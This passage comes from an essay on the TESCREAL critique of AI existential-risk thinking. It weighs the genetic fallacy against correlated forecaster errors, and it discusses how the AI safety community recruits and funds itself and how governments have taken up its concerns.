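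Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied from the left in 2023. They called the attack on TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that groups together philosophies whose principles are incompatible, and they argued that socialists have their own long tradition of placing hope in technology. Bell and Taillandier's history supports them on the last point. No single political programme connects Bernal's socialism, the Extropians' libertarianism and Hughes's social democracy.

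However, rivals can share an assumption. The eugenics movement included both socialists and conservatives, who agreed that society should take an interest in heredity but disagreed about nearly everything else. Gebru and Torres can therefore make their case even if transhumanists disagree about politics, but they need to show that a particular eugenic belief survived among transhumanists and still affects how people build AI. They have better evidence that the belief survived than that it affects AI development.

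### What an idea's origin can show

An argument can be sound even if bad people thought of it first. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were both eugenicists, and they developed many of the statistical methods that researchers now use to detect racial bias. Likewise, the strength of I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines depends on its premises, not on who repeats it.

The origins of an argument matter more when people can't check its conclusion and have to rely on judgement. For example, Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's early fears about nanotechnology came from a circle that took Drexler's writing very seriously. An outsider who knew this would have had a reason to discount their forecasts, even without being able to assess the engineering.

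The same caution applies to agreement within a group. Suppose *n* people make equally reliable forecasts, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. Their average forecast is then only as reliable as that of this many independent people:

*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

If the correlation *r* between forecasters' errors is 0.5, a hundred forecasters provide about as much information as two independent ones. Nobody knows the right value of *r* for people who worry about AI, but it is probably well above zero for those who learned the subject from the same few books and forums.

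Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues described how such a community works in a study that *First Monday* also published in 2024. They looked at online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argued that these activities reinforce one another. A student might discover AI safety on a forum, get career advice from an effective altruist organisation, then enter a competition that the same community judges. Most academic fields also train and reward their own members, but AI safety was unusual in how much of its early money came from a few donors who already shared its main concern. It also relied heavily on forecasts that nobody could check for years.

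Background also affects which problems people choose to work on. Someone who came to the subject from public health or the labour movement would probably not share Bostrom's view that a contented future without technological maturity is a catastrophe. They might also ask sooner who will own the machines.

Governments have since taken up some of the community's concerns. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) examines the unstated assumptions behind claims about existential risk from AI. It notes that a speech to the European Parliament echoed the 2023 warning about extinction, and that Bengio became chair of a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI. Bengio made his name with neural networks and was never part of the transhumanist movement, so his concern, like Hinton's, is better evidence of danger than another warning from a former Extropian would be.

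A community that recruits through its own forums is less likely to hear from people whom AI already harms, such as those the police arrested because a face-recognition program misidentified them. These people have a stake in the debate even if they know nothing about superintelligence, because governments are deciding how to divide their limited money and staff for AI between preventing extinction and preventing mistakes like these.
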